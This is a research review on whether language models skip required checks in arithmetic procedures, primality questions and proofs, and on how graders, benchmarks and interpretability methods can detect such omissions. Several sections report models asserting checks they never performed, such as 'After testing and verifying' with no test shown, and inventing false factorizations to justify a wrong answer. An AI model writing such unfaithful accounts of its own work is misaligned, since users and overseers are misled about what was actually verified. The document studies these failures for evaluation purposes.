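*When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) tests 15 models on arithmetic procedures with no branches. Each procedure starts with two numbers and repeatedly combines earlier results by addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. A typical step is "S5 = S4 / S2". The model receives all the steps and has to return the last value. The benchmark has 55,000 examples, each with between 5 and 95 steps.

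Average accuracy on the first answer fell from 63% with 5 steps to 20% with 95. It also fell by about 24 percentage points when a step could use results from up to seven steps back instead of only the most recent ones. When the first answer was wrong, the models almost never gave a correct one later in the same output.

Panda and colleagues then compared the number of steps the models wrote out with the number in the procedure. For Qwen3-4B, the share of traces with exactly the right number was 54 percentage points lower for 95-step procedures than for 5-step ones, and traces with too few steps made up nearly all of the difference. The share fell less for the largest models, by 13 points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 20 for Kimi-K2.5. It barely changed for OpenAI's open model with 120 billion parameters, but that model often gave an answer without writing out any steps, so its figure is weak evidence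 about omissions.

The procedures contain no conditions to test, so these missing steps are not skipped checks. They resemble the "skipping statements" cases, and they show that some models leave out more of a procedure as it gets longer. They can't account for the whole drop in accuracy, because models also failed more often to produce an answer in the required format, and repeated multiplication led to enormous numbers that are hard to calculate by hand. None of the 15 models was a commercial frontier model.

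### Models of late 2026

The strongest models now write far better code than any of those above, but they may not simulate programs better, because the two skills can develop separately. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* cites an experiment in which training an 8-billion-parameter model on records of Python runs raised its CRUXEval score from 44.6% to 73.9%. Its score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, stayed at about 18%.

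*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 recent models without tools on tasks that most people find easy. Of the 544 prompts, 160 belong to a "Math & Algorithmic" group, which includes sorting lists, editing strings and manipulating symbols by fixed rules. These tasks require the same step-by-step execution as simulating a program.

The prompts come in families of four close variants. Kelly and colleagues ran each prompt six times and calculated two scores. The first is accuracy on a single try, and the second is the chance of answering all four variants correctly on four tries each, which takes 16 correct answers out of 16.

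| Model | Single try, all tasks | 16 out of 16, all tasks | 16 out of 16, Math & Algorithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 75.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% | 30.0% |

The best models are very reliable at short procedures, but some that score above 90% on a single try are much less consistent. The benchmark deliberately includes only prompts that at least one earlier model had failed on, so its error rates are higher than a random sample of easy tasks would give.

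Errors also tend to recur on the same prompts. If GPT-6.2 Astra's 2.2% of failures occurred at random, it would answer only about 70% of prompts correctly all 16 times. The actual figure is 92.4%, because it answers most prompts correctly every time and a few wrongly almost every time. If skipped checks follow the same pattern, running a model again will often reproduce the skipped check.

When Kelly and colleagues switched Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low reasoning effort, its 16-out-of-16 score on the Math & Algorithmic tasks fell from 97.5% to 55.1%. The model may have skipped more steps at low effort, but the researchers graded only its final answers.

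Another model sorted the wrong answers by cause. About three quarters came from misreading images. Only 132 were slips in carrying out a simple text procedure, and the smallest models made 111 of those. In 42 of the 132, the tested model worked out the correct result step by step and then wrote down a different answer, so a skipped check could explain at most the other 90.

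## Do models check divisors when asked whether a number is prime?

Early chat models mostly didn't check divisors. In 2023 GPT-4 called three out of four primes composite and made up factors for them. Later models do better, but researchers have mostly graded only the yes-or-no answer, and a model can correctly answer "prime" without trying any divisors.

### Answering first, factoring afterwards

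In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) picked 500 random primes between 1,000 and 20,000 and asked OpenAI's ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and GPT-4 whether each was prime. The models nearly always began with "Yes" or "No" and gave an explanation afterwards.

The right answer was always yes. When a model said no, it then justified the answer, usually with a factorization. GPT-4 claimed that 9677 is 13 × 745, which is 9685. It also gave 10733 as 3 × 3577 (which is really 10731) and 9791 as 13 × 751 (really 9763).

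Zhang and colleagues then asked the same model about each factor separately in a new session, for example whether 9791 is divisible by 13. They also repeated the original questions with "Let's think step by step" added, so that the model would reason before answering.

| Model | Wrong answers | False factorizations the model rejected when asked separately | Wrong answers with reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
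| ChatGPT | 339 of 500 (67.8%) | 125 of 339 (36.9%) | 2 of 500 (0.4%) |
| GPT-4 | 374 of 500 (74.8%) | 346 of 374 (92.5%) | 37 of 500 (7.4%) |

"How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball" uses the term "snowballing" for cases where a model commits to a wrong answer and then makes further false claims to stay consistent with it, including claims it would reject in isolation. This explanation fits GPT-4 well but ChatGPT less well, because ChatGPT accepted most of its false factors even in a fresh session and may simply have been bad at division.

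GPT-4's 92.5% may also overstate its ability. All the numbers were prime, so "no" was the right answer to every follow-up question about a proposed factor, and GPT-4 already tended to answer "no" to the original questions. Including some follow-up questions about real divisors would have shown how much of the score came from that tendency.

If a model writes a line like "13 × 745 = 9677" after it has answered whether the number is prime, that line can't have influenced the answer, even though it looks like a check.

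### What a single pass can do

Zhang and colleagues use complexity theory to explain the wrong first word. A language model produces each token (a word or part of a word) in one pass through a fixed number of layers. A layer can do many calculations in parallel, but when each calculation needs the result of the one before, the number of layers limits how many can be done in sequence. A model that gives its answer first must choose "Yes" or "No" in one such pass.

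Earlier theoretical work by Merrill and Sabharwal had shown that a single pass can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Roughly, these are problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve however long the input is. Zhang and colleagues argue that testing for primes is probably not in this class, though this is unproven. If it were, it could be done with a tiny amount of working memory, which they consider unlikely.

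The argument also applies only to numbers above a certain size, as the paper acknowledges in a footnote, and numbers below 20,000 are probably too small. Checking one takes at most 34 divisions, one for each prime up to 141. No division depends on the result of another, so a network could in principle do them all at once. It could also memorize the 2,094 primes in the range. The theory therefore doesn't explain why GPT-4 failed on 9677. That failure probably has more to do with what the model had learned.

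*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) shows how large the gap can be between what models can do in theory and what they actually do. One of its tasks amounts to adding a list of numbers modulo 60, which a model can in theory do perfectly in a single pass. Open models could do it when they wrote out the steps. When the researchers replaced those steps with filler of the same length, every model's performance fell to the baseline, just as it did on a task with a lower theoretical ceiling. The models had learned to work step by step and didn't use the single-pass method.

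Writing out steps removes the depth limit, because each remainder the model writes becomes input for the next pass. That fits the drop in GPT-4's error rate from 74.8% to 7.4%. But in 35 of the 37 remaining errors, GPT-4 made a false claim that it rejected when asked separately. Limited depth also doesn't explain why a model with room to write skips a division, as in the 13195 case, where dividing 2639 by 7 would have shown that 2639 isn't prime.

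### Where the false factors come from

In *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025) looked at where such factors come from. In one example, which they list under the open models Olmo-7B and Llama-70B, a model is asked whether 10463 is prime and told to answer yes or no first, then give a factorization if the answer is no. The output is "No", followed by 103 × 101.

That product is 10403, which is 60 too small, and 10463 is prime. Multiplying the factors reveals the error, but comparing the last digits doesn't, because they match.

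Sun and colleagues argue that models often respond to a few fragments of a prompt and neglect the rest. They measure the association between a fragment s of the prompt and a fragment o of the output like this:

Ψ(o, s) = log [ P(o appears in the output, given that s is in the prompt) / P(o appears in the output) ]

A value of zero means that s does not affect how likely o is, and a positive value means that s makes o more likely. On this account, a model gives a false answer when the fragments that favour that answer outweigh those that favour the true one.

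To find which fragments of a prompt were responsible for the false output, the researchers made 512 altered versions of the prompt by swapping random tokens for similar ones, then searched for the combination of fragments most strongly associated with that output. For 10463, this was "104", "63" and "prime".

They then put those fragments into unrelated text and kept the instruction about factorization. One new prompt was a sentence about a figure called 10463, the "prime defendant" in a trial. The answer was again 103 × 101. Another contained the number 10310463 among random words, and the answer was 103 × 100101. That product is 10,310,403, which is also 60 short.

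When Sun and colleagues kept half of a prompt's tokens, Llama-70B repeated its false factors about 70% of the time and Olmo-7B about 29%. These rates are probably higher than usual because the researchers chose the 100 prime questions on which the same false output recurred most often.

The associations seem to come from the training data. Olmo's training text is public, so Sun and colleagues could count how often documents containing a trigger also contained the false output. This frequency had a correlation of 0.72 with how often Olmo reproduced that output. But the figure combines primes with other subjects, such as senators and planets, and it doesn't establish where 103 × 101 came from. One guess is that it came from lists of primes, where 101 and 103 appear side by side.

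This account complements snowballing. After answering "No" prematurely, the model needs a factorization to support that answer, and it takes the numbers from familiar fragments. It can do both without dividing anything.

### The cost of checking each answer

Checking a claimed factorization takes one multiplication, and sometimes less. The last digit is enough to refute all three of GPT-4's examples above. For instance, 13 × 745 must end in 5, but 9677 ends in 7.

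A claim that a number is prime costs much more. The square root of 9677 is about 98.4, so trial division has to cover all 25 primes below 100:

| Divisors | Remainders |
|---|---|
| 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 | 1, 2, 2, 3, 8 |
| 13, 17, 19, 23, 29 | 5, 4, 6, 17, 20 |
| 31, 37, 41, 43, 47 | 5, 20, 1, 2, 42 |
| 53, 59, 61, 67, 71 | 31, 1, 39, 29, 21 |
| 73, 79, 83, 89, 97 | 41, 39, 49, 65, 74 |

No remainder is zero, so 9677 is prime. Simple rules for 2, 3 and 5 save three of the divisions, which leaves 22.

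If a model called a random four-digit number prime after ruling out only 2, 3, 5 and 7 as divisors, it would be right about half the time. About 23% of whole numbers are not divisible by any of these, while about 12% of four-digit numbers are prime.

A model that answered "prime" without checking any divisors would be right on all 500 numbers that Zhang and colleagues used, because they were all prime. ChatGPT's error rate of 0.4% is therefore weak evidence of how many divisors it tried. Zhang and colleagues also noticed that models that reasoned first sometimes reached the right answer through invalid steps. A better test would include composite numbers like 8633, which is 89 × 97, because a trace that stops before 89 will miss its factors.

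### Tests of later models

Rahman and Mishra (2025), in *A Fragile Number Sense*, gave five chatbots 100 problems, 25 of which were about whether a number was prime. The chatbots were OpenAI's o1 and o1-mini, Google's Gemini 1.5, Microsoft's Copilot and a version of Claude. They gave each chatbot the test three times around New Year 2025.

The numbers ranged from 5 to a 54-digit prime. Ten had the form 2^p − 1. Five of those were prime, which makes them Mersenne primes, and the other five were composite.

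The o1 model did about as well on primes as on advanced calculations, where it had scored above 80%. The other four models scored lower, at about the same level as each other. At least 17 of the 25 numbers are prime, so a chatbot that always answered "prime" would have scored at least 68%, and a middling score is therefore no evidence that a model checked any divisors.

The chatbots had most trouble with large primes, but size didn't affect their answers on Mersenne primes, and they often called the lookalikes prime. This looks more like recognizing a familiar form than searching for divisors. Dividing by 7 is enough to show that one of the lookalikes, 2^27 − 1 (134,217,727), is composite.

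Some correct answers could also come from models recognizing the numbers. Rahman described the same experiment earlier, in *Large Language Models in Numberland* (2025), and mentioned copying some of the long primes from Wikipedia's page on prime numbers. Nobody can confirm a 54-digit prime by trial division, which would require dividing by primes up to about 6 × 10^26. A chatbot would have to use a much faster test, run code or rely on memory.

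The prompts invited the chatbots to explain their reasoning but didn't require it. Rahman and Mishra grouped the errors by type of number and didn't report which divisors the chatbots had tried in their traces. They later tested newer reasoning models without letting them use code, but only on a different puzzle, the 24 game.

A small pilot from late 2025 also suggests that yes-or-no questions about numbers were harder for models than calculations. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, Todasco (2025) gave several models 100 questions and told them to answer as briefly as possible. Judging by the paper's percentages, 34 were yes-or-no questions and 66 had numerical answers.

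| Model | Yes-or-no questions | Numerical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2% | 98.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.3% | 92.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 91.2% | 100% |

The yes-or-no questions also covered perfect squares and divisibility, and Todasco doesn't give a separate score for primes. But in the paper's printed sample of 25 questions, seven of the ten yes-or-no questions are about primes. The full set was small, so Gemini's 88.2% amounts to four mistakes.

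No comparable test of the strongest models of late 2026 seems to exist, but they are unlikely to fail because of multiplication. In *LLM Mental Math*, an informal test updated in June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got every multiplication right, including 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, which no model had solved in May 2025. Models that multiply this well should be able to reject 103 × 101 as a factorization of 10463 if they do the multiplication.

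Proving that a large number is prime takes a lot of work, even for a model that never makes an arithmetic mistake. One of Todasco's questions is whether 67273901 is prime. If it is, proving it by trial division takes 1,028 divisions, and a trace that skips some of them will still end with the right answer.

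## How can a missing check be detected, especially behind a correct answer?

Suppose a model simulates the countdown for the largest prime factor of 15 and writes, "None of the numbers from 14 down to 6 divides 15. 5 divides 15. So the largest prime factor is 5." Every sentence is true, including the answer, but the trace skips the program's test of whether 5 is prime. The same reasoning on 13195 gives 2639, which is not prime.

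A skipped check may leave no false line for a grader to find, unlike an arithmetic error such as "91 divided by 7 leaves 1". To notice the omission, a grader has to know which tests the conclusion depends on and look for each of them in the trace.

### Scoring only the answer

Outcome scoring means grading only the final answer, while process scoring means grading the individual steps. Outcome scoring takes little work, and *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that developers typically train reasoning models this way, rewarding them only for a correct answer in the right format.

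Scoring only the final answer passes the trace for 15, as it would for any other product of exactly two primes. Such products make up 34 of the 74 composite numbers up to 100 (46%) and 299 of the 831 up to 1,000 (36%), so a model that never tested for primality would still get those percentages right.

Testing a model on inputs where skipping a check changes the answer can help reveal that the check is missing. For example, if a model did well on products of two primes and badly on numbers with more prime factors, a tester could suspect a skipped check without reading any traces. But to find such inputs, the tester has to guess in advance which check is missing.

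### Comparing the trace with the real run

When the task is to simulate a program, researchers can run the program and compare its actual behaviour with the model's predictions. *Reasoning Runtime Behavior of a Program with LLM* compares both intermediate behaviour and output, and tests whether a model's predictions are logically consistent with one another.

For 13195, such a comparison reveals the mistake immediately, because the trace stops at 2639 while the real loop continues. For 15 it may reveal nothing, because the real loop and the trace both stop when `i` is 5 and return 5. The omission then shows up only if the model has to report every condition it evaluates, as in Beger and Dutta's line-listing task.

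Requiring a complete list can make a valid shortcut look like skipped checks, though. If a trace uses one argument about quotients to rule out every number from 13194 down to 2640, a strict comparison would count 10,555 missing passes.

*Assessing Coherency and Consistency of Code Execution Reasoning by Large Language Models*, a paper for the software engineering conference ICSE 2026, adds a test of coherence. A simulation is coherent if it obeys the ordinary logic of execution, even if some of its values are wrong. The test is meant to catch suspicious correct outputs, which a model may have reached through a shortcut, a hallucination or leaked test data. In *CES Leaderboard*, Liu, Chen and Jabbarvand sort each model's results into four groups by whether the reasoning is coherent and whether the output is correct.

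Across 16 models, 81.42% of the simulations of HumanEval programs were coherent. About 38% of all simulations were coherent with a correct output, 43% were coherent with a wrong output, and 19% were incoherent. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 were among the least coherent, mostly because they took shortcuts in natural language.

By this definition, a model is incoherent if it judges 2639 composite and returns it anyway, but coherent if it wrongly judges 2639 prime and returns it, because the return follows from the judgement. The test is therefore good at finding contradictions between a guard and the branch taken, but it can't find one if the model never gives a value for the guard. Asking for the value would supply it, but would also prompt the model to do the check it might otherwise have skipped.

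The same paper compares a model's performance across different tests of one program. It rates the consistency as random in 48.87% of cases and weak in 45.37%, which leaves about 6% strong. This supports testing several inputs per program, since a correct prediction on one input is weak evidence that the model will be correct on another.

### Grading the steps

Most reasoning has no program to run, so someone has to read it. For *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), two experts labelled more than 1,000 traces from four models as faithful or unfaithful. Among the traces with correct answers, they judged 605 faithful and 185 (23%) unfaithful. The most common sign of unfaithfulness was step skipping, at 24.36%.

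The experts agreed closely in the end, but only after discussing their disagreements and discarding the cases they couldn't settle. They were also judging whether the text reflected the model's real reasoning, which they couldn't observe. A skipped step made them suspicious, but that step wasn't necessarily a required check. The models were fairly weak, and the most recent was Gemini 2.5 Flash.

*ProcessBench* (2024) is closer to the question of soundness. It contains 3,400 maths solutions, and a grader must find the first wrong step or declare the whole solution correct. Human annotators had found faulty steps behind many correct answers, and the share rose with the difficulty of the problems:

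| Source of problems | Correct answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 3.5% |
| MATH (school competitions) | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad level) | 51.8% |

These figures include every kind of mistake. ProcessBench is also awkward to use for omissions, because a missing step has no line to mark. In the trace for 15, the grader would have to mark "So the largest prime factor is 5", even though the statement is true and only the word "so" is wrong.

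*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) still uses the benchmark to test process reward models, which score each step of a solution. A model's score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on sound ones, so a model that passes every solution gets zero. A model trained on automatically generated labels did very badly, which suggests that good step labels are still hard to produce without human annotators.

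*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) sorts errors into types, including missing conditions or premises that leave a logical gap, so omissions can be compared with plain false statements. The scores below combine performance on wrong and correct steps, and 100 is perfect.

| Grader | Missing conditions | False statements |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 81.6 | 84.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63.3 | 68.2 |
| 14 process reward models (average) | 54.4 | 61.5 |

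Missing conditions were harder for all three to detect, and the gap was widest for the process reward models. This is the most direct evidence that omissions are harder for graders to detect than errors, although the differences are modest. GPT-4o had inserted the errors into correct solutions, so they may not resemble the gaps that reasoning models leave on their own. DeepSeek-R1 graded only a sample of 394 cases. A later benchmark, *Socratic-PRMBench* (2025), groups its tests by reasoning pattern instead.

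### Unsupported conclusions in Putnam problems

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) looked for bad reasoning behind correct answers to problems from the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition for undergraduates. They searched for "unfaithful illogical shortcuts", clearly invalid steps that help a model reach its answer and that the model never acknowledges.

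The search had four stages:

1. They kept 215 of 326 problems, excluding those with easily guessed answers, such as yes-or-no questions.
2. They discarded every solution with a wrong answer.
3. They had a model identify the steps that the stated argument depended on.
4. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered eight yes-or-no questions about each step, and the researchers then read every solution it had flagged.

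One of the eight questions is whether the step contains an obviously invalid deduction, such as concluding that "all cases have been considered" after looking at only a few. Others are whether the model later abandons the step or admits the mistake.

| Model | Correct answers | With a shortcut | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended reasoning on | 114 | 5 | 4.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended reasoning off | 69 | 13 | 18.8% |
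| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning model) | 172 | 2 | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81 | 3 | 3.7% |
| QwQ 32B Preview (reasoning model) | 115 | 1 | 0.9% |
| Qwen 72B | 41 | 10 | 24.4% |

The paper gives shortcut rates of 2.44% for QwQ and 8.70% for Qwen 72B, but these match 1 of 41 and 10 of 115, which swaps the two models' totals. The table uses each model's own total. Elsewhere the paper lists 51 correct answers for Qwen 72B, which would make its rate about 20%. With either total, the reasoning model in each pair took fewer shortcuts.

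In one example, the problem asks for which positive integers n there are positive integers a, b and c with

2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ.

The correct answer is n = 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended reasoning off, found that n = 1 works. For n = 2 it tried only one combination, a = 1, b = 2 and c = 2, which failed. It then wrote "After careful examination of the constraints" and concluded that no solution exists for any n of 2 or more.

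A short argument can rule out the infinitely many cases that one failed example leaves open. For n of 3 or more, a, b and c must all be even, and for n = 2 they must all be divisible by 3. Dividing out the common factor gives a smaller solution of the same equation, and this can't repeat forever with positive integers. The model's answer needed an argument like this, but its trace had only the sentence in which the model announced an examination.

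Qwen 72B did much the same on a problem from 1963. It wrote "After testing and verifying" and gave the right value, but the trace contains no test. A count of phrases that sound like checking would have wrongly included this one.

Some of the shortcuts rest on false claims rather than skipped checks, and the search leaves out cases where a model openly admits a gap. Looking only at correct answers also misses many shortcuts. The researchers generated two new solutions to each of the 13 problems where Claude 3.7 Sonnet had taken a shortcut with extended reasoning off. Shortcuts appeared in 17 of the 26 new solutions, and only 5 of those 17 reached the right answer.

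The rates also depend heavily on the judge. The newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 130 solutions across the six models, compared with the 34 in the table. The two judges agreed on 98.3% of individual steps, but most steps are unremarkable, so the counts can still differ widely. The 34 were what remained after manual review. The 130 apparently weren't manually reviewed, and some of them are probably false alarms.

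### Skipped check or unintended method?

In a broader audit from August 2026, *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues found many more shortcuts. They examined 3,528 solutions by eleven models to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, looking for "solution hacking", where a model gets the right answer by searching, guessing or working backwards from a candidate instead of using the reasoning the problem was meant to test.

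The share of correct answers in this category ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1. It was 21.0% for GPT-5.5 and 23.7% for Claude Opus 4.8. Among all solutions, right or wrong, the rate was 2.2% on easy problems, 28.3% on competition problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions.

Ren and colleagues also calculated a score that credits only correct answers without a shortcut. GPT-5.5 fell from 48.1% to 38.0%. (CoT-Pass@K, another metric, likewise requires sound reasoning as well as a correct answer.)

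But one of their main examples suggests that a shortcut of this kind often isn't a skipped check. The problem gives a 32-digit number N and asks for the six consecutive primes whose product is N. The model took the sixth root of N, about 200,162, and tested the odd numbers between 200,130 and 200,200 for primality. It then multiplied runs of candidates until a product equaled N.

Ren and colleagues object that this replaces the number theory the problem was designed to test, and say that the model verified only that the candidates match the product. But a match is enough here. If six primes multiply to N, no other set of primes does, because every whole number greater than 1 has exactly one prime factorization. The primality tests aren't strictly necessary, because the problem guarantees that N has exactly six prime factors. If N is a product of six numbers greater than 1, each must therefore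 be prime.

If the model did the multiplication exactly, its argument has no gap, although the method was unintended and an examiner might reasonably give it no credit. The model would have skipped a check if it had written "the product matches" without multiplying.

Ren and colleagues allow for this distinction in general. They accept candidate testing when it is a legitimate method and the test is conclusive. They also ask three questions about each solution:

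- Does the shortcut replace an essential step that the problem was meant to test?
- Does it bypass the ability being tested?
- Does the reasoning establish the answer, or only show that it fits some of the conditions?

Only the third is about soundness. The search for six primes does badly on the first two but passes the third, according to the argument above.

A chemistry example fails all three. A model had to identify a thallium salt that was 81% metal by mass. It recalled thallium sulfate, confirmed the 81%, and stopped. The answer was right, but the model had skipped required checks. It never calculated the percentages for thallium carbonate (87%) or thallium nitrate (77%), so it had no grounds for excluding them.

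The audit's percentages therefore don't measure how often checks are skipped. They include sound but unintended solutions and miss some cases. A panel of three models judged the solutions by majority vote, except that no model judged its own. Compared with experts, the panel missed 39% of the shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions.

Checking individual steps didn't solve the problem. Ren and colleagues tried a ProcessBench-style checker on solutions with correct answers. It passed every step in 14.7% of the shortcut solutions and flagged 53.0% of the clean ones, usually for small slips.

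One miss by an earlier version of the judge closely resembles the 2639 case. A model claimed to have done an exhaustive primality check on 987,643, which is 23² × 1867. The judge accepted the claim, but a human expert did the arithmetic and found that it was false. Trial division would have found the factor 23 at the ninth prime.

### Can smaller models check proofs?

Model graders commonly fail by accepting a claim without redoing the work. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) compared how two commercial models and four smaller open ones judged proofs of olympiad-level problems. Human experts had already graded the proofs.

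The main measure was balanced accuracy, which averages how often a model accepts correct proofs and how often it rejects flawed ones. It ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Naik and colleagues also asked for each verdict three times and counted how often all three agreed. The smaller models were up to about 25% behind on this measure of self-consistency.

The smaller models' main weakness was accepting flawed proofs, which they did 13.3 percentage points more often than the commercial models. The rates for rejecting correct proofs differed by only 1.1 points. In one case, GPT-OSS-120B read a proof with an incomplete case analysis, invented the missing justification, and accepted the proof. Someone grading the trace for 15 could easily do the same, since anyone who knows that 5 is prime may supply that fact without noticing that it is missing from the trace.

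Naik and colleagues used Claude Code to search for prompts that would prevent such failures. One of the resulting prompts, the "Non-Sequitur Detector", instructs the model to examine every "therefore", "thus", "hence" and "so" and verify that the premises support what comes next. Its examples of unsupported conclusions include calling a triple of numbers "primitive" (without a common factor) when nobody has checked for common factors. Another prompt uses the model's habit of filling gaps to find them. It has the model repair the proof and reject the original if it needed repairs.

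Across twelve such prompts, GPT-OSS-120B found the right error in 137 of 140 flawed proofs. No single prompt came close to that total, and with the strictest one the model found the error in 108. Strictness also led the model to reject correct proofs, up to 37.3% of them with some prompts.

For general use, the researchers built a different set of twelve calls and accepted a proof only if at least eight approved it. On one dataset, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2% and its self-consistency from 76.8% to 92.0%. A small model can therefore be a useful grader with the right instructions, though at about 85% balanced accuracy it still makes many mistakes. The human grades covered whole proofs and every type of flaw, so the study has no separate detection rate for missing checks.

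### Looking inside the model

A trace can omit a test that the model performed internally, and no amount of reading will settle that. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, tried to judge steps from the model's internal activity. Their method, circuit-based reasoning verification, works as follows:

1. They replace some of the model's internal components with substitutes called transcoders, which do nearly the same calculation using a small number of more interpretable features.
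2. For each written step, they draw a graph of which features influenced which others and, finally, the output.
3. They summarize the graph in numbers, such as how many features were active and how densely they were connected.
4. A separate classifier, trained on steps with known labels, predicts from those numbers whether the step is correct.

They tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B. The score in the table is the probability that the method ranks a random wrong step as more suspicious than a random correct one, so guessing gives 50%.

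| Task | Circuit-based method | Best other method tested |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic expressions | 92.5% | 76.5% |
| True-or-false logic | 75.9% | 58.8% |
| School word problems | 70.2% | 62.6% |

The results are good for arithmetic, but a classifier trained on arithmetic scored only 57.0% on word problems. Even for arithmetic, catching 95% of the wrong steps meant also flagging 37% of the correct ones.

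In one experiment, a model evaluating 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7) multiplied 7 by 14 too early. When Zhao and colleagues switched off a single feature associated with multiplication, the model added 7 before multiplying and reached the correct answer, 147. This suggests that the graphs capture something about why a step goes wrong.

The method classifies steps the model has written, so a skipped check has no graph to classify. The omission might be detectable in the next step, such as the one that returns 2639, but Zhao and colleagues didn't test this. They also consider the method too demanding for routine use, and they chose a model that doesn't produce the long, backtracking traces of reasoning models.

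### Measuring the omission rate

None of these methods directly counts skipped checks. A simple measure would be

omission rate = skipped required checks ÷ required checks reached.

A check is "reached" when the trace comes to a point where the program or argument needs it. If the trace performs the check or shows by argument that it is unnecessary, the check counts only in the denominator.

The formula depends on what counts as one check. In the reconstructed countdown for 13195, every number requires a divisibility test, and every divisor also requires a primality test. Counting from 13194 down to 2639 takes 10,556 divisibility tests and one primality test, for a total of 10,557 checks.

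| What the denominator includes | Skipped | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primality tests reached | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| All tests reached, if an argument justifies the jump to 2639 | 1 | 10,557 | 0.009% |
| All tests reached, if nothing justifies the jump | 10,556 | 10,557 | 99.99% |
| Primality tests in the full correct run | 1 | 11 | 9.1% |

The same mistake can produce a rate of almost zero or almost 100%. The second and third rows differ only in whether the model explained why no number above 2639 divides 13195, which is unclear from the short description by Abdollahi and colleagues. The last row doesn't follow the definition, because the trace stopped before it reached the other ten primality tests. The 0.6% that Abdollahi and colleagues report uses yet another denominator, the number of predictions.

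Counting one type of check at a time and reporting both numbers is most informative, because the easy divisibility tests then can't outweigh the primality tests. Counted this way, the trace for 15 also has an omission rate of 1 out of 1, which shows the missing check even though the answer is correct.

One trace with one primality test is weak evidence of a model's habits, so the counts need to cover many traces. A model that correctly rejected nine divisors of 13195 and then stopped at 35 would have a failure rate of 1 in 10. It would be much more careful than a model that stopped at 2639, but outcome scoring would give both the same score.

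Small skip rates can also add up to frequent wrong answers. Suppose a model skips each primality test with probability p, independently of the others, and accepts the number as prime whenever it skips. To get from 13195 down to 29, it has to reject ten composite divisors, so its chance of a correct answer is (1 − p)¹⁰, which is about 90% when p is 1% and about 35% when p is 10%.

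## Do skipped checks show a general lack of self-verification?

Skipped checks probably don't show a general lack of self-verification. Reasoning models often re-examine their own work, so a model that skips a test hasn't necessarily stopped checking. But most self-checks go over what the model has already written, so they are a poor way to find a test it never wrote.

### Three explanations and their predictions

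At least three explanations could account for the answer 2639:

| Explanation | What happened at 2639 | What else should be true |
|---|---|---|
| Rare checking | The model seldom checks anything | Traces contain few self-checks, and bad traces contain the fewest |
| Misplaced checking | The model checked something else, such as 5 × 2639 | Traces contain many self-checks, but few of them change anything |
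| Assumed result | The model could have tested 2639 but expected it to be prime | The same model does the test correctly when someone asks for it |

These can overlap. A model might assume that 2639 is prime and then spend its effort confirming that 5 × 2639 is 13195.

### How often do models check their own work?

Doubts about self-checking are older than reasoning models. In 2023 Huang and colleagues argued that language models couldn't reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. In 2024 Stechly and colleagues found that GPT-4 did worse on puzzles and planning problems when it criticized its own solutions, and better when a reliable external program checked them. In 2025 DeepSeek reported that its R1 model had developed self-checking during training that rewarded correct answers. Long and colleagues describe such training as scaling up a behavior that ordinary models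 show only occasionally.

In their own counts, reflective steps often made up a third or more of a trace, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that models rarely check their work. GPT-5 labelled the steps in two passes. It first decided whether each step, read alone, explicitly referred to the model's own reasoning, as in "I should check". It then read the surrounding steps to separate rechecks from changes of approach. A person who labelled 1,000 of the steps agreed with GPT-5 on 88.7% of them.

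The instructions for the first pass excluded steps that mainly calculate something, such as dividing 2639 by 7, so the counts are weak evidence about required checks.

Even if checking is not rare overall, bad traces may contain less of it than good ones. Yin, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Patterns for Efficient AI Coding*, collected 3,376 traces from DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller model trained on its output. The tasks were writing code, predicting what code returns, debugging, and translating between programming languages. Three other models judged whether each trace was consistent and moved coherently toward a solution, and two people settled the unclear cases. This gave 2,452 valid traces and 924 invalid ones, though a valid trace could still have a wrong answer.

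The researchers also had models divide each trace into actions, such as designing a solution or verifying a result. The averages were as follows:

| | R1, valid | R1, invalid | Smaller model, valid | Smaller model, invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 3,690 | 6,609 | 4,330 | 6,991 |
| Number of actions | 18.6 | 25.0 | 22.6 | 32.2 |
| Verifying, writing code and auxiliary remarks | 41% | 24% | 33% | 22% |
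| Designing, recalling knowledge and reflecting | 25% | 39% | 31% | 46% |

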